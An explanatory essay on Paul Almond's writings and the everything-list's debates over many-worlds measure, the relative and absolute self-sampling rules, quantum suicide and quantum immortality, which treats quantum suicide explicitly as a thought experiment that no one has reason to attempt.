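# Paul Almond and the everything-list on many worlds, measure and quantum immortality

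## Who is Paul Almond, and what is the everything-list?

Paul Almond is an independent writer who posted essays online in the 2000s and early 2010s about artificial intelligence, the existence of God, consciousness and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics (MWI). MWI is the view that the quantum wavefunction, the mathematical object that describes a physical system, never collapses to a single result, so every outcome of a quantum event occurs somewhere. The everything-list is an email group founded in 1998 to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. Almond and the list's members worked on many of the same puzzles, including how to weigh one version of a person against another and whether someone who believes MWI should expect to outlive every danger.

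### Almond's essays

The essays appeared on Almond's website, which has been offline since 2013. Most of them survive because Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, compiled a catalogue of Internet Archive copies on the website Reducing Suffering. It lists about 95 pieces, thirty of them on AI. According to the catalogue, a few others disappeared before the Archive captured them. One of these may be the seventh part of a series on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories deserve preference. The catalogue stops at part six, but a reader once thanked Almond for part seven by title.

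Two groups of Almond's essays are closest to the everything-list's concerns. Seven are on quantum suicide, several with the subtitle "Assuming you will survive quantum suicide may be simplistic". Another seven form the series *Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value*, about how the physical system that runs a mind affects how much that mind counts. There are also essays on uploading minds to computers. *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation*, a later essay by another writer, quotes one from 2006. In the 2006 essay, a technician who has lost the file holding someone's brain scan writes a program that fills an empty file with ones and zeros from a quantum random source. If MWI is true, some branch then contains the right file. The later essay adds the drawback that an outside observer who wants the lost person back will almost certainly be in one of the other branches.

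Almond's wider readership came largely through LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. In *Taking Occam Seriously*, posted there in May 2009, steven0461 (2009) linked to the essays. Almond noticed the visitors in the site's logs and joined the thread under the name PaulUK. Asked who the author was, Almond said that the articles were "all written in a private capacity" and that no university was involved as an employer. The thread also shows that archived copies may not reflect Almond's later views, because Almond left old articles up even after a change of mind, occasionally adding a note. Almond told one critic, for example, that an essay on why space has three dimensions no longer seemed convincing.

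In further comments in 2010, Almond called the evidence for MWI overwhelming, arguing that it is the most parsimonious theory in the only sense of parsimony that can be made precise. In this sense, extra assumptions, such as a special mechanism that collapses the wavefunction, make a theory less parsimonious, but implying many worlds does not. Almond therefore approached the topic of quantum suicide as a believer in many worlds, but still doubted the common claim that surviving it would prove the theory to the survivor.

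### The everything-list

The cryptographer Wei Dai started the list with a notice on 15 January 1998 to an older mailing list, Extropians, whose members discussed the far future of technology. Later that year he proposed b-money, a forerunner of bitcoin. In the notice, *ANNOUNCE*, Dai (1998) suggested some opening questions. What is the set of all possible universes? What probability should I give to being in one of them rather than another? Why does the future look more random than the past? He also named three papers as a basis for discussion. Nick Bostrom wrote about the Doomsday argument, which draws conclusions about humanity's future from one's own place in the order of births. Jürgen Schmidhuber took a computer scientist's view of the universe, and Max Tegmark asked whether the "theory of everything" might amount to a theory of every mathematical structure.

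The last idea gave the list much of its character. In *Re: Recent paper on MWI*, Jacques Mallah (1999), then a graduate student and one of the most combative early members, told an outsider that the list was basically arguments about whether all mathematical structures exist. That view, or the looser one that all possible worlds exist, is the everything hypothesis. But many of the list's worked examples came from MWI, because it offers many worlds whose mathematics is known. Earlier in the same thread, another member had drily called living forever through MWI "our favorite topic".

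Over the years the regulars included Russell Standish, a mathematician in Sydney who wrote a book drawing on the discussions, Bruno Marchal in Brussels, Hal Finney, Jesse Mazer, Stathis Papaioannou and Saibal Mitra. When Mallah came back in February 2009 to collect comments on a paper against quantum immortality, Standish (2009), in the thread *Jacques Mallah*, called the paper "disappointing", and several of the old participants resumed the dispute. In July 2025 John Clark (2025), in *Physicists disagree wildly on what quantum mechanics says about reality*, shared a survey of physicists from the journal *Nature*. Within a month Mitra, Quentin Anciaux, Brent Meeker and Bruce Kellett were arguing about whether MWI can account for probability at all.

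Limited searches of the everything-list archive for Almond's name found no post by Almond and no thread about the essays, but they do not prove that none exist. The two circles overlapped on LessWrong. Finney commented in the May 2009 thread, below a reader's extract from one of the quantum suicide essays, but was not replying to Almond. In March 2010, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai wrote to the everything-list to introduce LessWrong, where Dai was by then mostly posting. People on the list could easily have known the essays, and Almond could have known the list, but there is no record of either.

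### Branches and measure

One example can introduce the few terms both sides use. A device makes a single quantum measurement with two equally weighted outcomes, then lights a green lamp for one and a red lamp for the other. On the ordinary view, only one lamp lights. Under MWI, both lamps light, each in its own branch. A branch is a part of the wavefunction that no longer interacts noticeably with the rest and looks like a single world from inside. The person watching the device is also part of the wavefunction, so afterwards one version of that person has seen green and another has seen red.

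The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* treats "world" as a term people use to describe their experience, without a rigorous mathematical definition. Almond conceded much the same, but held that for practical purposes the split between branches is an objective fact once the parts have stopped interacting. Almond also rejected the complaint that MWI creates new worlds out of nothing. There is one wavefunction before and after the split, which Almond described as just being "sliced more thinly".

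The thickness of a slice is its measure. Quantum mechanics gives each outcome a number called an amplitude, and the measure of a branch is the square of the amplitude's size. For the two-lamp device, each amplitude is 1/√2, so each branch has measure 1/2. The Born rule says that this squared number is also the probability of seeing the outcome in an experiment.

Counting branches gives the same result as adding up their measure when the branches have equal weights, but the two methods can give very different results when the weights are unequal. Kellett and Anciaux argued about this in 2025. Suppose a device gives green a measure of 0.9 and red 0.1. Ten runs produce 1,024 possible sequences of colours, and under MWI all of them occur. Only eleven contain nine or more greens, so by a count of sequences, hardly anyone should see the proportion of greens that quantum mechanics predicts. But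 those eleven make up about 74 per cent of the total measure.

Kellett objected that the same 1,024 sequences occur whatever the amplitudes are, with one observer at the end of each, so most observers will have records that contradict the Born rule. Anciaux replied that the amplitudes determine how much each sequence weighs. Kellett called that circular, because treating squared amplitudes as weights is the Born rule, which was the point in dispute. The charge has some force against anyone who claims to derive probability from MWI without further assumptions. But Kellett's alternative, weighting every sequence equally, is also an assumption, and it fits the experiments badly. Sequences can occur whatever the amplitudes are and still differ in weight, and by Kellett's own formula their amplitudes differ whenever the device is lopsided. Almond, like most of the list, took squared amplitude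 as the measure and reasoned from there.

Measure can also apply to observer-moments rather than branches, as it does in many of these arguments. An observer-moment is a shortest unit of someone's experience, treated as something one could find oneself having, such as seeing the green lamp come on. The observer-moments of seeing green and seeing red each have measure 1/2.

### Quantum suicide and the two sampling rules

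The quantum suicide thought experiment differs from the example only in that the experimenter survives if the outcome is green and dies if it is red. Under MWI, the experimenter is then alive in a branch of measure 1/2 and dead in another of equal measure. After ten runs, the branch with a survivor has measure 1/1,024. Some branch contains a survivor after any number of runs.

It is only a thought experiment, meant to illustrate a question about probability, and these arguments give no reason to attempt it. Even on the most hopeful reading, the branches where the person has died are as real as the others, and the people in them really grieve.

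Quantum immortality is the further claim that, if MWI is true, a person should expect always to experience survival. MWI and the set-up imply that a surviving branch exists, but the claim about what to expect also needs a rule, beyond the physics, for getting from measures to expectations. Believers in MWI disagree about that rule. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, a recent philosophical paper, counts Tegmark among the "immortalists", who hold that a person can only ever be on a branch where they are alive. The "mortalists", who include the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace, think the experimenter's situation is no different from that of someone in a single world governed by chance.

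The everything-list had split over this by the end of its second year, and its members named the competing rules. Under the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), you reason as if your next observer-moment were drawn only from those that continue your present one. Under the absolute self-sampling assumption (ASSA), you reason as if your present observer-moment were drawn from all observer-moments in proportion to measure.

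In the harmless version of the device, someone waiting for the lamp has two possible next moments of equal measure. Under the RSSA, they should give each the ordinary probability of one half. In the quantum suicide version, only the green continuation is left, so its probability is one. This is as true at the tenth run as at the first. The shrinking measure has no effect because each step compares only the continuations that exist.

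Under the ASSA, the shrinking measure affects what an observer should expect. For simplicity, the wait before the first run and the time after each run each count here as one observer-moment, and everybody else is left out. The moment before the first run has measure 1, the survivor's moment after it has 1/2, the next has 1/4, and so on. Over ten runs these add up to 2,047/1,024, so a moment drawn at random by measure has one chance in 2,047 of being the one after the tenth run. With the harmless lamps, the 1,024 branches after ten runs still have a total measure of 1, and the chance that a random moment comes from that last stage is one in eleven. The ASSA is compatible with the survivor's existence, but it implies that a survivor's experience is very untypical and that nobody should count on having it.

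Jesse Mazer thought both rules could be right, and in June 2005 he offered the list an analogy. Each observer-moment is like a tank of water that constantly pumps water into other tanks. The amount of water in a tank represents the moment's absolute measure, and the rates of flow out of it represent the chances of what comes next. If every tank takes in as much as it pumps out, the amounts stay constant and the two sets of numbers are consistent. A drop of water always has another tank to flow into, as the RSSA requires, but it spends little of its time in tanks that represent extreme old age. The analogy led Mazer to an odd possibility, "immortality with amnesia", in which a dying person's experience might fade into simpler and simpler moments and then build up again as somebody else's.

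Standish (2005), in *Re: Many Pasts? Not according to QM*, accepted that an absolute and a relative measure can exist side by side, but thought nobody could follow both assumptions, because they call for different measures when reasoning about oneself. "At least formally RSSA implies immortality, where ASSA does not," wrote Marchal (2007) in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, a thread that Dai had opened, adding that this need not resemble the immortality religions promise.

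People did not always define the labels the same way. Mallah, who by July 2000 was describing the camps as "the ASSA (correct) and RSSA (idiotic)", took the absolute sample to run over all observer-moments. In reply, Standish (2000), in *Re: PhD-thesis on Observational Selection Effects*, described it as running over the moments of one individual's life. Standish also suggested that the two rules answer different questions, and that the quarrels came from posing the questions badly. The suggestion has some merit, because "What will I see next?" and "How typical is what I am seeing now?" are different questions, and the device shows that their answers can differ greatly.

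Almond's comments on LessWrong lean towards the second question. In one, Almond says that you should be surprised to find yourself in an observer-moment of low probability, however you came to be in it. Another is about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. Almond asks why, if cryonics works and leads to an immensely long life, you are having one of the rare early moments of that life when almost all of them lie in the far future. Almond raised the point without taking a position and could think of at least one answer. This kind of question arises naturally under the ASSA but hardly at all under the RSSA.

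## Would surviving quantum suicide show that many worlds is true?

Almond already believed in the many-worlds interpretation (MWI) on grounds of parsimony, without needing an experiment. Elsewhere on LessWrong, Almond tied the choice between theories to the number of bits it takes to state each one. At most 2^1,000 theories take exactly 1,000 bits to state. The more a theory specifies, the smaller the share of possible worlds that fit it. By that standard, adding a collapse rule makes a theory longer, but having more worlds does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that accepting the other worlds also simplifies physics by removing fundamental randomness and action at a distance.

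Almond found it strange that people who object to all those worlds accept huge numbers of stars and galaxies. Nor does anyone claim that the backs of objects exist only when observed, just to keep down the amount of stuff in the universe. This is a good answer to the complaint that MWI is extravagant, but a weaker reason to think the other worlds exist, because we can walk round an object to see its back but have no such way to check on branches that have stopped interacting with ours. Supporters such as the physicist David Deutsch make a similar comparison, saying that MWI enlarges our picture of the universe much as Copernican astronomy did. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects that comparison in *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*.

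A LessWrong post, *A note on the description complexity of physical theories*, grants that MWI is almost certainly simpler than the older Copenhagen interpretation, if simplicity means the length of a program that generates the predictions. But a programmer can rewrite a program for classical mechanics so that its inner workings match a different formulation of the theory while its output stays the same. Simplicity can affect how plausible MWI seems at the outset, but no ordinary experiment can decide between two theories that predict the same observations. Quantum suicide attracted attention because it seemed to offer at least one person a way around this.

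### Energy and thin slices

Parsimony would count for little if MWI broke a basic law of physics. A LessWrong reader asked how MWI could be consistent with the conservation of energy, since a second world would need energy from somewhere when one world becomes two. Almond answered that one wavefunction is "sliced more thinly", and added that each new world receives a share of the old one's energy according to its measure. On this account, people in the new worlds notice no change because they measure the energy of particles, not of the wavefunction.

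Another commenter, a declared opponent of MWI, replied that this misread the theory. When a quantum state combines several possibilities, its energy is the average of their energies, weighted by their measures. Suppose the two-lamp device and its surroundings hold 100 joules. After the split each branch still holds 100 joules, and the average is ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100. A contributor to the Physics Forums thread *Conservation of energy in Everett's MWI* gives the same explanation. Another participant reports Sean Carroll's view that each subdivision contributes less energy than the original, which agrees with this explanation. In the example, each branch contributes 50 joules to the average, although anyone inside it would measure 100.

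Almond admitted that he had over-generalised in saying that every split-off world must have less energy than its parent, but he still held that the energy associated with each world must fall on average as worlds multiply. This is true of a world's contribution to the total energy but, as the critic pointed out, false of the energy that physicists normally talk about. The mistake is not evidence against MWI, which conserves energy at least as well as collapse does. A third commenter noted that when a collapse picks one energy out of several, the average energy of the measured system can change.

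The correction does matter for quantum suicide, though. People in a branch of tiny measure could work out its measure only from what has happened to them, because the branch is not faint or short of energy and nothing in it looks thin to them.

### The survivor's evidence

Turchin (2018), in *Forever and Again*, a survey of the literature on quantum immortality, writes that the roboticist Hans Moravec, Bruno Marchal of the everything-list and the physicist Euan Squires each proposed the quantum suicide thought experiment before Max Tegmark popularised it in 1998. In *Quantum Suicide*, another Physics Forums thread, greypilgrim presents Tegmark's argument that an experimenter who has survived n rounds can rule out collapse theories with a certainty of 1 − 0.5ⁿ, or about 99.9 per cent after ten rounds. The chance of surviving ten rounds is 1 in 1,024 if there is only one world, whereas if MWI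 is true, some version of the experimenter was bound to survive. The argument assumes that a fatal result comes too quickly for anyone to experience it. It is supposed to convince only the experimenter, and an assistant who is watching cannot draw the same conclusion.

The probability that MWI is true also depends on how likely MWI seemed beforehand, so it is not quite the 99.9 per cent. Suppose someone gives MWI a 10 per cent chance and a single-world theory the other 90. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, multiplies the odds by how many times likelier the evidence is on one theory than on the other. If survival is certain under MWI and has a chance of 1/1,024 otherwise, the odds for MWI go from 1:9 to 1,024:9, a probability of about 99.1 per cent. Someone who started at one in a million would reach only 0.1 per cent. Tegmark's formula gives nearly the right answer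 for a person who began with even odds.

### Almond's objection

In August 2010 a LessWrong commenter asked whether surviving ten rounds of quantum suicide should change the experimenter's estimate of MWI. It seemed that it should, yet an outside observer with the same data would have no reason to change theirs. Almond granted that MWI might well be true, and that the experimenter might even be right to expect to continue. But he argued that observer-moments differ in measure, and that repeated survival puts the experimenter in moments with very little of it. Someone in a low-measure moment should be "just as surprised" to be there as if they had got there by ordinary luck. If so, MWI doesn't make survival less surprising, and the survivor has no reason to credit MWI with explaining it.

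On Almond's view, the likelihood of survival under MWI in the illustration equals the survivor's measure, 1/1,024. The single-world theory gives the same figure. Both likelihoods halve with each further round, so the odds stay at 1:9 and the probability at 10 per cent.

Almond added that a person who seems to be in an extremely low-measure moment may have reason to suspect a trick. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the experimenter initially gives a one in a thousand chance that the device is a dud, which never does anything. A dud makes survival certain, so after ten rounds its probability is about 51 per cent, and after twenty it is 99.9 per cent. Almond thought that surviving this way could threaten a person's mental health, since it would put them in a situation they could not rationally believe they were in.

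The suspicion of a dud, like the main objection, assumes that survival is not certain under MWI. If it is certain, a dud explains survival no better than MWI does, and with the 10 per cent starting probability for MWI, the probability of a dud after ten rounds is only about 1 per cent.

Almond also wrote two essays on the subject, both listed in the Reducing Suffering catalogue. In the title of one, he denies that surviving repeatedly is a sign that MWI is true, "even to the person doing it". The other offers "a stronger version of the argument". Turchin dates them to 2010 and 2011 and reports that Almond spent significant time proving that no number of survivals could establish MWI. Turchin gives this conclusion but not the steps leading to it, so it is unclear from the summary what made the second version stronger.

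### Which likelihood is right?

The harmless version of the two-lamp device shows why it isn't enough to say that somebody was bound to survive. If you run it ten times and write down the colours, the exact sequence you get has a chance of 1/1,024 on a single-world theory, whereas under MWI some version of you is certain to see it. If that certainty were the right likelihood, any sequence would raise the probability of MWI from 10 per cent to 99, and you could know this before switching the device on. A LessWrong commenter made this point with quantum coins. A defender of the survivor's argument replied that you must name the sequence in advance. But naming it does not change the chance that you will be the one who sees it, which is 1/1,024 on either theory.

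*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* reports that David Papineau applies the same reasoning to survival: I learn that I am the survivor, not only that there is one, and MWI does not make that any likelier. Nick Bostrom makes a related point. If we discard observations because an infinite universe contains an observer for every possible observation, science becomes impossible, since observation no longer has predictive power. Turchin cites this as a difficulty for people like Almond. It seems a bigger difficulty for the survivor, because the survivor's argument relies on somebody being bound to make the observation, while Almond's keeps the observation and gives it a low probability.

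Another LessWrong commenter put the objection as a dilemma. Either you take it as given that the observer is alive, and survival has probability one on both theories, or you do not, and it is equally improbable on both. "You can't have it both ways." In the ten-round example the options are these:

| How survival is treated | Likelihood under MWI | Likelihood in a single world | MWI afterwards, from 10% |
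|---|---|---|---|
| Being alive is not assumed; measure counts as chance | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 10% |
| Being alive is assumed on both theories | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Survival is certain under MWI only | 1 | 1/1,024 | 99.1% |

The best reply is that survival is importantly different from the lamp example. When I see green, I could have found myself seeing red, so I learn something from being the one who saw green. After quantum suicide, there is no other version of me I could have turned out to be. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that "I am the survivor" then means only that the survivor is the survivor. The remaining evidence is that someone survived at all, which MWI guaranteed and the single-world theory made very unlikely.

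This reply avoids the dilemma, at least on its own terms. The defender can say that neither calculation takes being alive as given, and that the likelihoods differ because the theories differ about whether a survivor will exist. To Almond's side, this still looks like conditioning on being alive under one theory and not the other, because the fatal outcomes contain no experimenter on either theory, yet the defender ignores their weight under MWI and counts it in full under a single-world theory. The defender answers that a fatal outcome in a single world would have been the whole of reality, while under MWI it is only part of a reality that also contains a surviving experimenter.

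Both sides' arithmetic is sound, but they disagree about what it takes for me to have survived. If one continuation in a branch of measure 1/1,024 is enough, the likelihood under MWI is one, but if the chance of being there falls with the measure, the likelihood is 1/1,024. Almond takes the second view, which has the advantage of treating survival like every other quantum event. Believers in MWI already need measure to explain why the lopsided device shows green about nine times out of ten, so they need a reason to ignore it when the outcome is fatal. The fact that no one experiences the fatal outcome is some reason, but it does not by itself show that a low-measure branch should count as much as a high-measure one.

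Almond's "just as surprised" is not exact either, if it means drawing a random observer-moment as the ASSA prescribes. In the earlier example of ten runs, a random moment had one chance in 2,047 of being the one after the tenth run. In a single world, there is one chance in 1,024 that all eleven of the survivor's moments happen, and then one in eleven that a random one of them is the last, which makes one in 11,264. Survival now favours MWI by a factor of 5.5, enough to raise a 10 per cent credence in MWI to about 38 per cent. But this effect comes from leaving out the rest of the person's life. If a thousand earlier moments are included, the factor drops to 1.01, so Almond's equality is very nearly right for anyone with a normal past.

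The assistant is a further complication for those who accept the 99 per cent. Under MWI there is an assistant in every branch, but those who see the experimenter alive after ten rounds have only 1/1,024 of the measure. In a single world, the chance of seeing the experimenter alive is also 1/1,024, so an assistant who started out giving MWI a 10 per cent probability should stay there. The survivor and the assistant could then share every record and still disagree, with the survivor at 99 per cent and the assistant at 10. One LessWrong defender accepted this and called it a case where "Bayesians should agree to disagree". The disagreement is coherent, since "I am alive" and "you are alive" are different pieces of evidence, but it is odd, and Almond's view avoids it.

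Even on the survivor's reasoning, survival would be evidence for something broader than MWI. One LessWrong commenter observed that it supports MWI together with the assumption that every surviving future self continues your experience. Turchin points out that an infinitely large universe would also contain copies of a person who live on, even without quantum branching. Suppose that half of the 90 per cent originally given to single-world theories belongs to versions with infinite space, and that such copies count as survivors. Ten survivals would then raise the probability of MWI from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent.

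## Should anyone expect to survive through other branches?

Almond also argued against expecting to survive every danger through other branches. Someone who already believes MWI might expect this, even if survival is no evidence for the theory, because some branch will always contain a survivor. Turchin reports Almond's argument and dates it to 2011. It probably comes from the essay that the Reducing Suffering catalogue lists as *Quantum Suicide and Inconsistency*.

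If there is only one world, it is consistent to say that a person's experiences stop when they die. Believers in quantum immortality accept this, but once they add other branches, they say the person cannot die. Almond thought this was illogical, because if death made sense when the fatal branch was the whole world, it still makes sense when there are other branches.

The argument works well against one popular case for quantum immortality, the inference from "nobody can experience being dead" to "I will always find myself alive". If there were only one world, nobody could experience being dead there either, yet people would still die. According to Mark William O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, the philosopher David Wallace makes much the same objection. O'Brien answers that the other branches make a difference, because only MWI guarantees a survivor who carries on the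 person's memories and intentions. On this view, the person's mental life continues unbroken, and death in one branch only prevents a split into two people.

An immortalist can therefore avoid the inconsistency by defining death as having no continuation anywhere. By that definition, an event that would be a death if there were only one world may not be one if there are many, just as deleting a file destroys it only if there is no other copy. Almond's argument then depends on whether a person is enough like a file for the comparison to hold.

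### Measure or information

Turchin's reply to Almond is roughly that if identity depends on measure, a drop in measure might amount to death, but if it depends only on information, the number of copies doesn't matter. He adds that he is not on Mars now, but that doesn't make him dead there. If his absence from a branch counted as a death, he argues, he would be dying in millions of ways every second.

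The comparison with Mars is not very convincing, because I was never there, whereas the person in a fatal branch had a life up to that point. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, illustrates this by supposing that the victims take several minutes to die. During those minutes, the dying copies gain nothing from the existence of the unharmed ones. The survivors are physically the same whether the others die slowly or at once, so Mallah concludes that a quick death leaves things no better. An immortalist can reply that if death comes at the moment of branching, the fatal branch never contains a separate person who could lose anything.

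The everything-list had argued about copies since its first year. In November 1998 Mallah wrote that if there were 100 copies of you and somebody killed 50, you would be 50 per cent likely to be killed. Hal Finney replied that if the copies were identical, you would still be alive. Stathis Papaioannou offered a harder case in the 2009 thread on Mallah's paper. Two computers run the same minute of a simulated person's experience. Both stop, and a third computer loads the saved data and runs the next minute. The number of copies has halved, but Papaioannou thought the person should expect the next minute with certainty. Mallah answered that this depended on how you define the person.

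Mallah treats a halving of measure as equivalent, for all practical purposes, to a 50 per cent chance of death. That is hard to believe in the case of Papaioannou's simulated person, who would seem to have nothing to fear. But Mallah has a good reason for thinking that the number of copies matters. In a large enough universe, matter will occasionally fall together by chance into a brain. These accidental observers come in many more varieties than evolved ones, but each variety has far fewer copies. If the number of copies didn't matter, we should expect to be accidental observers, but we seem to have evolved. This is a reason to use measure when asking what sort of observer I am likely to be. Finney could accept that and still say that I survive when half of my copies stop.

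### The argument from age

Mallah's other main argument starts from the fact that you are not extraordinarily old. In an early version, posted to the list in April 1999, Mallah wrote that if MWI made the average observer immortal, this would disprove MWI, because we don't seem to be drawn from an immortal population. In the paper, Mallah divides observations into those made within a normal lifespan and those made after it. If life after the normal span continues forever at full measure, it contains infinitely more observer-moments than the normal span, so the chance of finding yourself at an ordinary age is zero. Since you find yourself at an ordinary age, there is no such infinite afterlife.

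The argument allows for an endless tail of ever rarer survivors, as long as the tail's total measure is finite. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has 80 ordinary years and then 10,000 more, all of equal weight. The chance that a random year falls before the age of 80 is 80/10,080, or about 0.8 per cent. Now suppose instead that the weight halves every year after 80. The later years have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to about one ordinary year, so the chance of being under 80 is 80/81, or about 99 per cent. Someone who gave the two possibilities even odds, and then noticed that they were 35, should become more than 99 per cent confident of the second.

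In a comment that Mallah quotes, Max Tegmark agreed that if the case for immortality were flawless, "I should expect to be the oldest guy on the planet". He thought the case failed because self-awareness fades gradually in ordinary dying, with no sudden cut-off that would leave only the healthy branches. Mallah thought this was irrelevant, because a faint remnant of a person in one branch does not affect the fully conscious versions in others. In his view, the shrinking measure of those versions prevents immortality.

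### How the list answered

Standish objected to the argument from age on the grounds that if measure falls with age, we should expect to be "neonatal infants". Mallah rightly replied that death reduces measure but growing up doesn't. A person who develops into N different versions has the same total measure, spread over all of them. If 10 per cent of people die between the ages of 4 and 30, then someone who must be either 4 or 30 has a 47 per cent chance of being 30. Adulthood also lasts longer than childhood, so it isn't surprising to find yourself an adult.

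Papaioannou raised a more serious objection. Suppose you did something very risky as a child and survived. Most of your observer-moments are now childhood ones, but you will not jump back into them. Papaioannou was applying the relative self-sampling assumption (RSSA), which considers only what can follow the present moment, while Mallah's argument uses the absolute version (ASSA). Mallah answered that nothing random happens when a person branches. Either you become all your successors or, if you are only an observer-moment, they are other people. Either way, you have to decide how much you care about them, and Mallah thought you should care in proportion to their measure.

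Quentin Anciaux rejected the idea of an absolute measure over observer-moments. Mallah had tried to define the RSSA precisely as the claim that a person's total measure never changes, and then to derive absurdities from it. He argued, for example, that if total measure never changed, the accidental brains that existed in tiny amounts soon after the Big Bang would have kept their numerical advantage forever. Anciaux said that this argument did not apply to the RSSA, which concerns only the chances of one moment following another. Bruno Marchal told Mallah it was courageous to discuss the paper there "after the RSSA wins on the ASSA on this list".

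Anciaux's complaint seems fair, because believers in quantum immortality needn't claim that measure stays constant. They can accept the second set of numbers in the illustration, including the 99 per cent, and still say that a 90-year-old should expect to reach 91 because some version of them will. Mallah would reply that this isn't "immortality in any meaningful sense". The argument from age does rule out an endless life with undiminished measure, but quantum mechanics doesn't predict one.

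The RSSA does not guarantee that survival would be pleasant, either. Standish thought that it implied only a "good innings", followed by something unpredictable, such as senility, rebirth as someone else or life as an upload. The philosopher David Lewis expected worse, an endless life in an ever more damaged body. Prince (2012), in *QTI and eternal torment*, asked the list about a paper in which István Aranyosi tries to avoid this conclusion on the grounds that people lose consciousness before they die. One member, Pierz, replied that a person cannot tell in advance which branches are dead ends, and that some version of the person enters every one of them. Pierz concluded that people should expect what normal statistics predict right up to the brink of death. He found it absurd that experience should then stop obeying those statistics, and suggested assuming that they hold at death too. This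 is close to Almond's argument, although Pierz was happy to think that experience continues after death.

Turchin takes immortality through other branches seriously and considers it one of the strongest arguments against suicide, because the surviving versions of the person would probably be badly injured. Mallah wrote the paper partly out of fear that belief in quantum immortality would lead to deaths.

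### Cryonics and early moments

In 2010, Almond asked why, if cryonics will give someone an immensely long life, that person should be experiencing one of its early moments. This question has the same structure as the argument from age, and Almond compared it to the Doomsday argument. Unlike Almond, Mallah took a position on the general case and held that an ordinary age is strong evidence against a very long finite afterlife as well as an infinite one.

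Suppose, using the numbers from the illustration, that someone gives cryonics a 5 per cent chance of working, and that success means 10,000 more years. The probability of being under 80 is 100 per cent if cryonics fails and 0.8 per cent if it works. By Bayes' rule, the argument would then cut the 5 per cent to about 0.04 per cent, although the person has learned nothing about freezing, brains or future medicine.

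One possible answer, which Almond may or may not have had in mind, is that a longer life also contains more moments in which you might have found yourself. If you first favour each possibility in proportion to the number of moments it contains, the two effects cancel exactly and the chance goes back to 5 per cent, because both lives contain the same 80 early years. The same adjustment would undo Mallah's argument against a long finite afterlife. The adjustment is controversial because it favours theories with more observers before anyone has looked at the evidence.

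People who judge survival by measure have another reason to distinguish cryonics from quantum immortality. Successful revival could preserve a large share of a person's measure for thousands of years, whereas each round of quantum suicide reduces the survivors' measure.

### Gambling with a whole civilization

According to Turchin, Almond suggested in 2008 that quantum suicide could be a "universal problem solver", and that a version involving entire civilizations could explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien life in such a large universe. Turchin gives no details, but the scheme might work as follows. A civilization needs an answer that is hard to find but easy to check. A quantum device makes a random guess, and if the guess is wrong, the whole civilization instantly ceases to exist, leaving nobody to grieve. The civilization then survives only in branches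 where it has the right answer.

If the answer is 20 bits long, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible guesses, so the survivors have only about one millionth of the original measure. The destruction doesn't make success more common. A civilization that made the same guess but survived being wrong would have an identical successful branch, and the civilization in the other branches could try again. Mallah suggests valuing the future by multiplying the measure of each outcome by how good life is there, then adding up the results. By that standard, the answer would have to make life more than a million times better to make up for the lost measure.

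An unreliable device would cause further trouble. Suppose it has a one in 10,000 chance of failing to destroy anything after a wrong guess. Branches with a wrong answer and a failed device would then have about 105 times the measure of those with the right answer, so roughly 99 per cent of the surviving measure would belong to people whose problem was still unsolved. Turchin credits Almond with the term "low measure marginalization" for this kind of effect, in which strange ways of surviving dominate once normal survival becomes very improbable.

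The arithmetic supports the idea as an answer to the Fermi paradox. Neighbours watching from a safe distance would have about a one in a million chance of still seeing the civilization after a single 20-bit gamble, so almost all observers would see an empty sky. But the explanation works only if nearly every civilization takes the gamble before sending out probes or signals that would outlast it. Any civilization that cared about measure would refuse, and a few refusals would be enough to make the sky look inhabited.

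### What it costs to reject quantum immortality

O'Brien's September 2025 paper reopened the dispute from the immortalist side. O'Brien aims it at believers in MWI who want very little in their picture of reality beyond the wavefunction, and counts Wallace, Sean Carroll and perhaps David Papineau among them. O'Brien argues that they can reject quantum immortality only by accepting things they would rather do without.

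One difficulty concerns fine-tuning, the apparent fact that slightly different physical constants would have made life impossible. Many people explain it by supposing that there are many universes and that observers can exist only in the hospitable ones. The philosopher Roger White objects that this doesn't explain why this universe is hospitable. O'Brien points out that Papineau's case against treating survival as evidence for MWI has the same form, with "I" in place of "this universe". Anyone who accepts Papineau's argument should then accept White's too, yet Wallace, Carroll and Papineau have all shown sympathy for the many-universes explanation. O'Brien adds that both arguments depend on a person or universe having an essence, beyond all its observable features, that makes it the one it is.

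Mallah had already offered a way to keep the explanation of fine-tuning while rejecting the survivor's argument. If 200 people out of 10 billion try quantum suicide once, about 100 survive. The chance that a random person is one of those survivors is about 100 in 10 billion, with or without MWI, so being one is no evidence either way. Fine-tuning is different because a single inhospitable universe would have no observers. This reasoning compares numbers of observers and doesn't require a hidden essence. Mallah admits one exception. If you were the only observer who ever existed, surviving many rounds and living long afterwards would support MWI. For everyone else, the first drawback O'Brien describes seems avoidable.

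O'Brien's second challenge, about what to expect beforehand, is harder to answer. "What should I expect?" can mean "What will happen?" or "Where will I find myself?" The Born rule answers the first question. For the second, O'Brien leaves out branches where the person has no successor, much as someone wondering what home they could give a child ignores futures in which they have no child. Mortalists reply that a rational person must care about every branch. But Wallace admits having no conclusive argument for this, and O'Brien thinks mortalists must either treat it as a basic fact about value or assume that each person was on a particular branch all along. Neither option fits comfortably with a reality made of little more than a wavefunction.

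But the comparison with the child leaves out the most important part of the decision. Someone deciding whether to take a deadly risk should consider more than what the survivors would see, just as someone deciding whether to have a child considers more than what the home would be like. O'Brien accepts that people can care about the other branches, for example for their families' sake, and denies only that reason requires a purely self-centred person to do so.

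O'Brien imagines a future in which cheap fusion power has been running for twenty years. Physicists then discover that the reactors should destroy the world within minutes, instantly and without warning. The survivors conclude that MWI is true and that they are in the rare branches where this hasn't happened. At first the mortalists are terrified, but decades pass, the reactors stay on and most people become immortalists. O'Brien takes this as a sign that immortalism is the easier view to live with.

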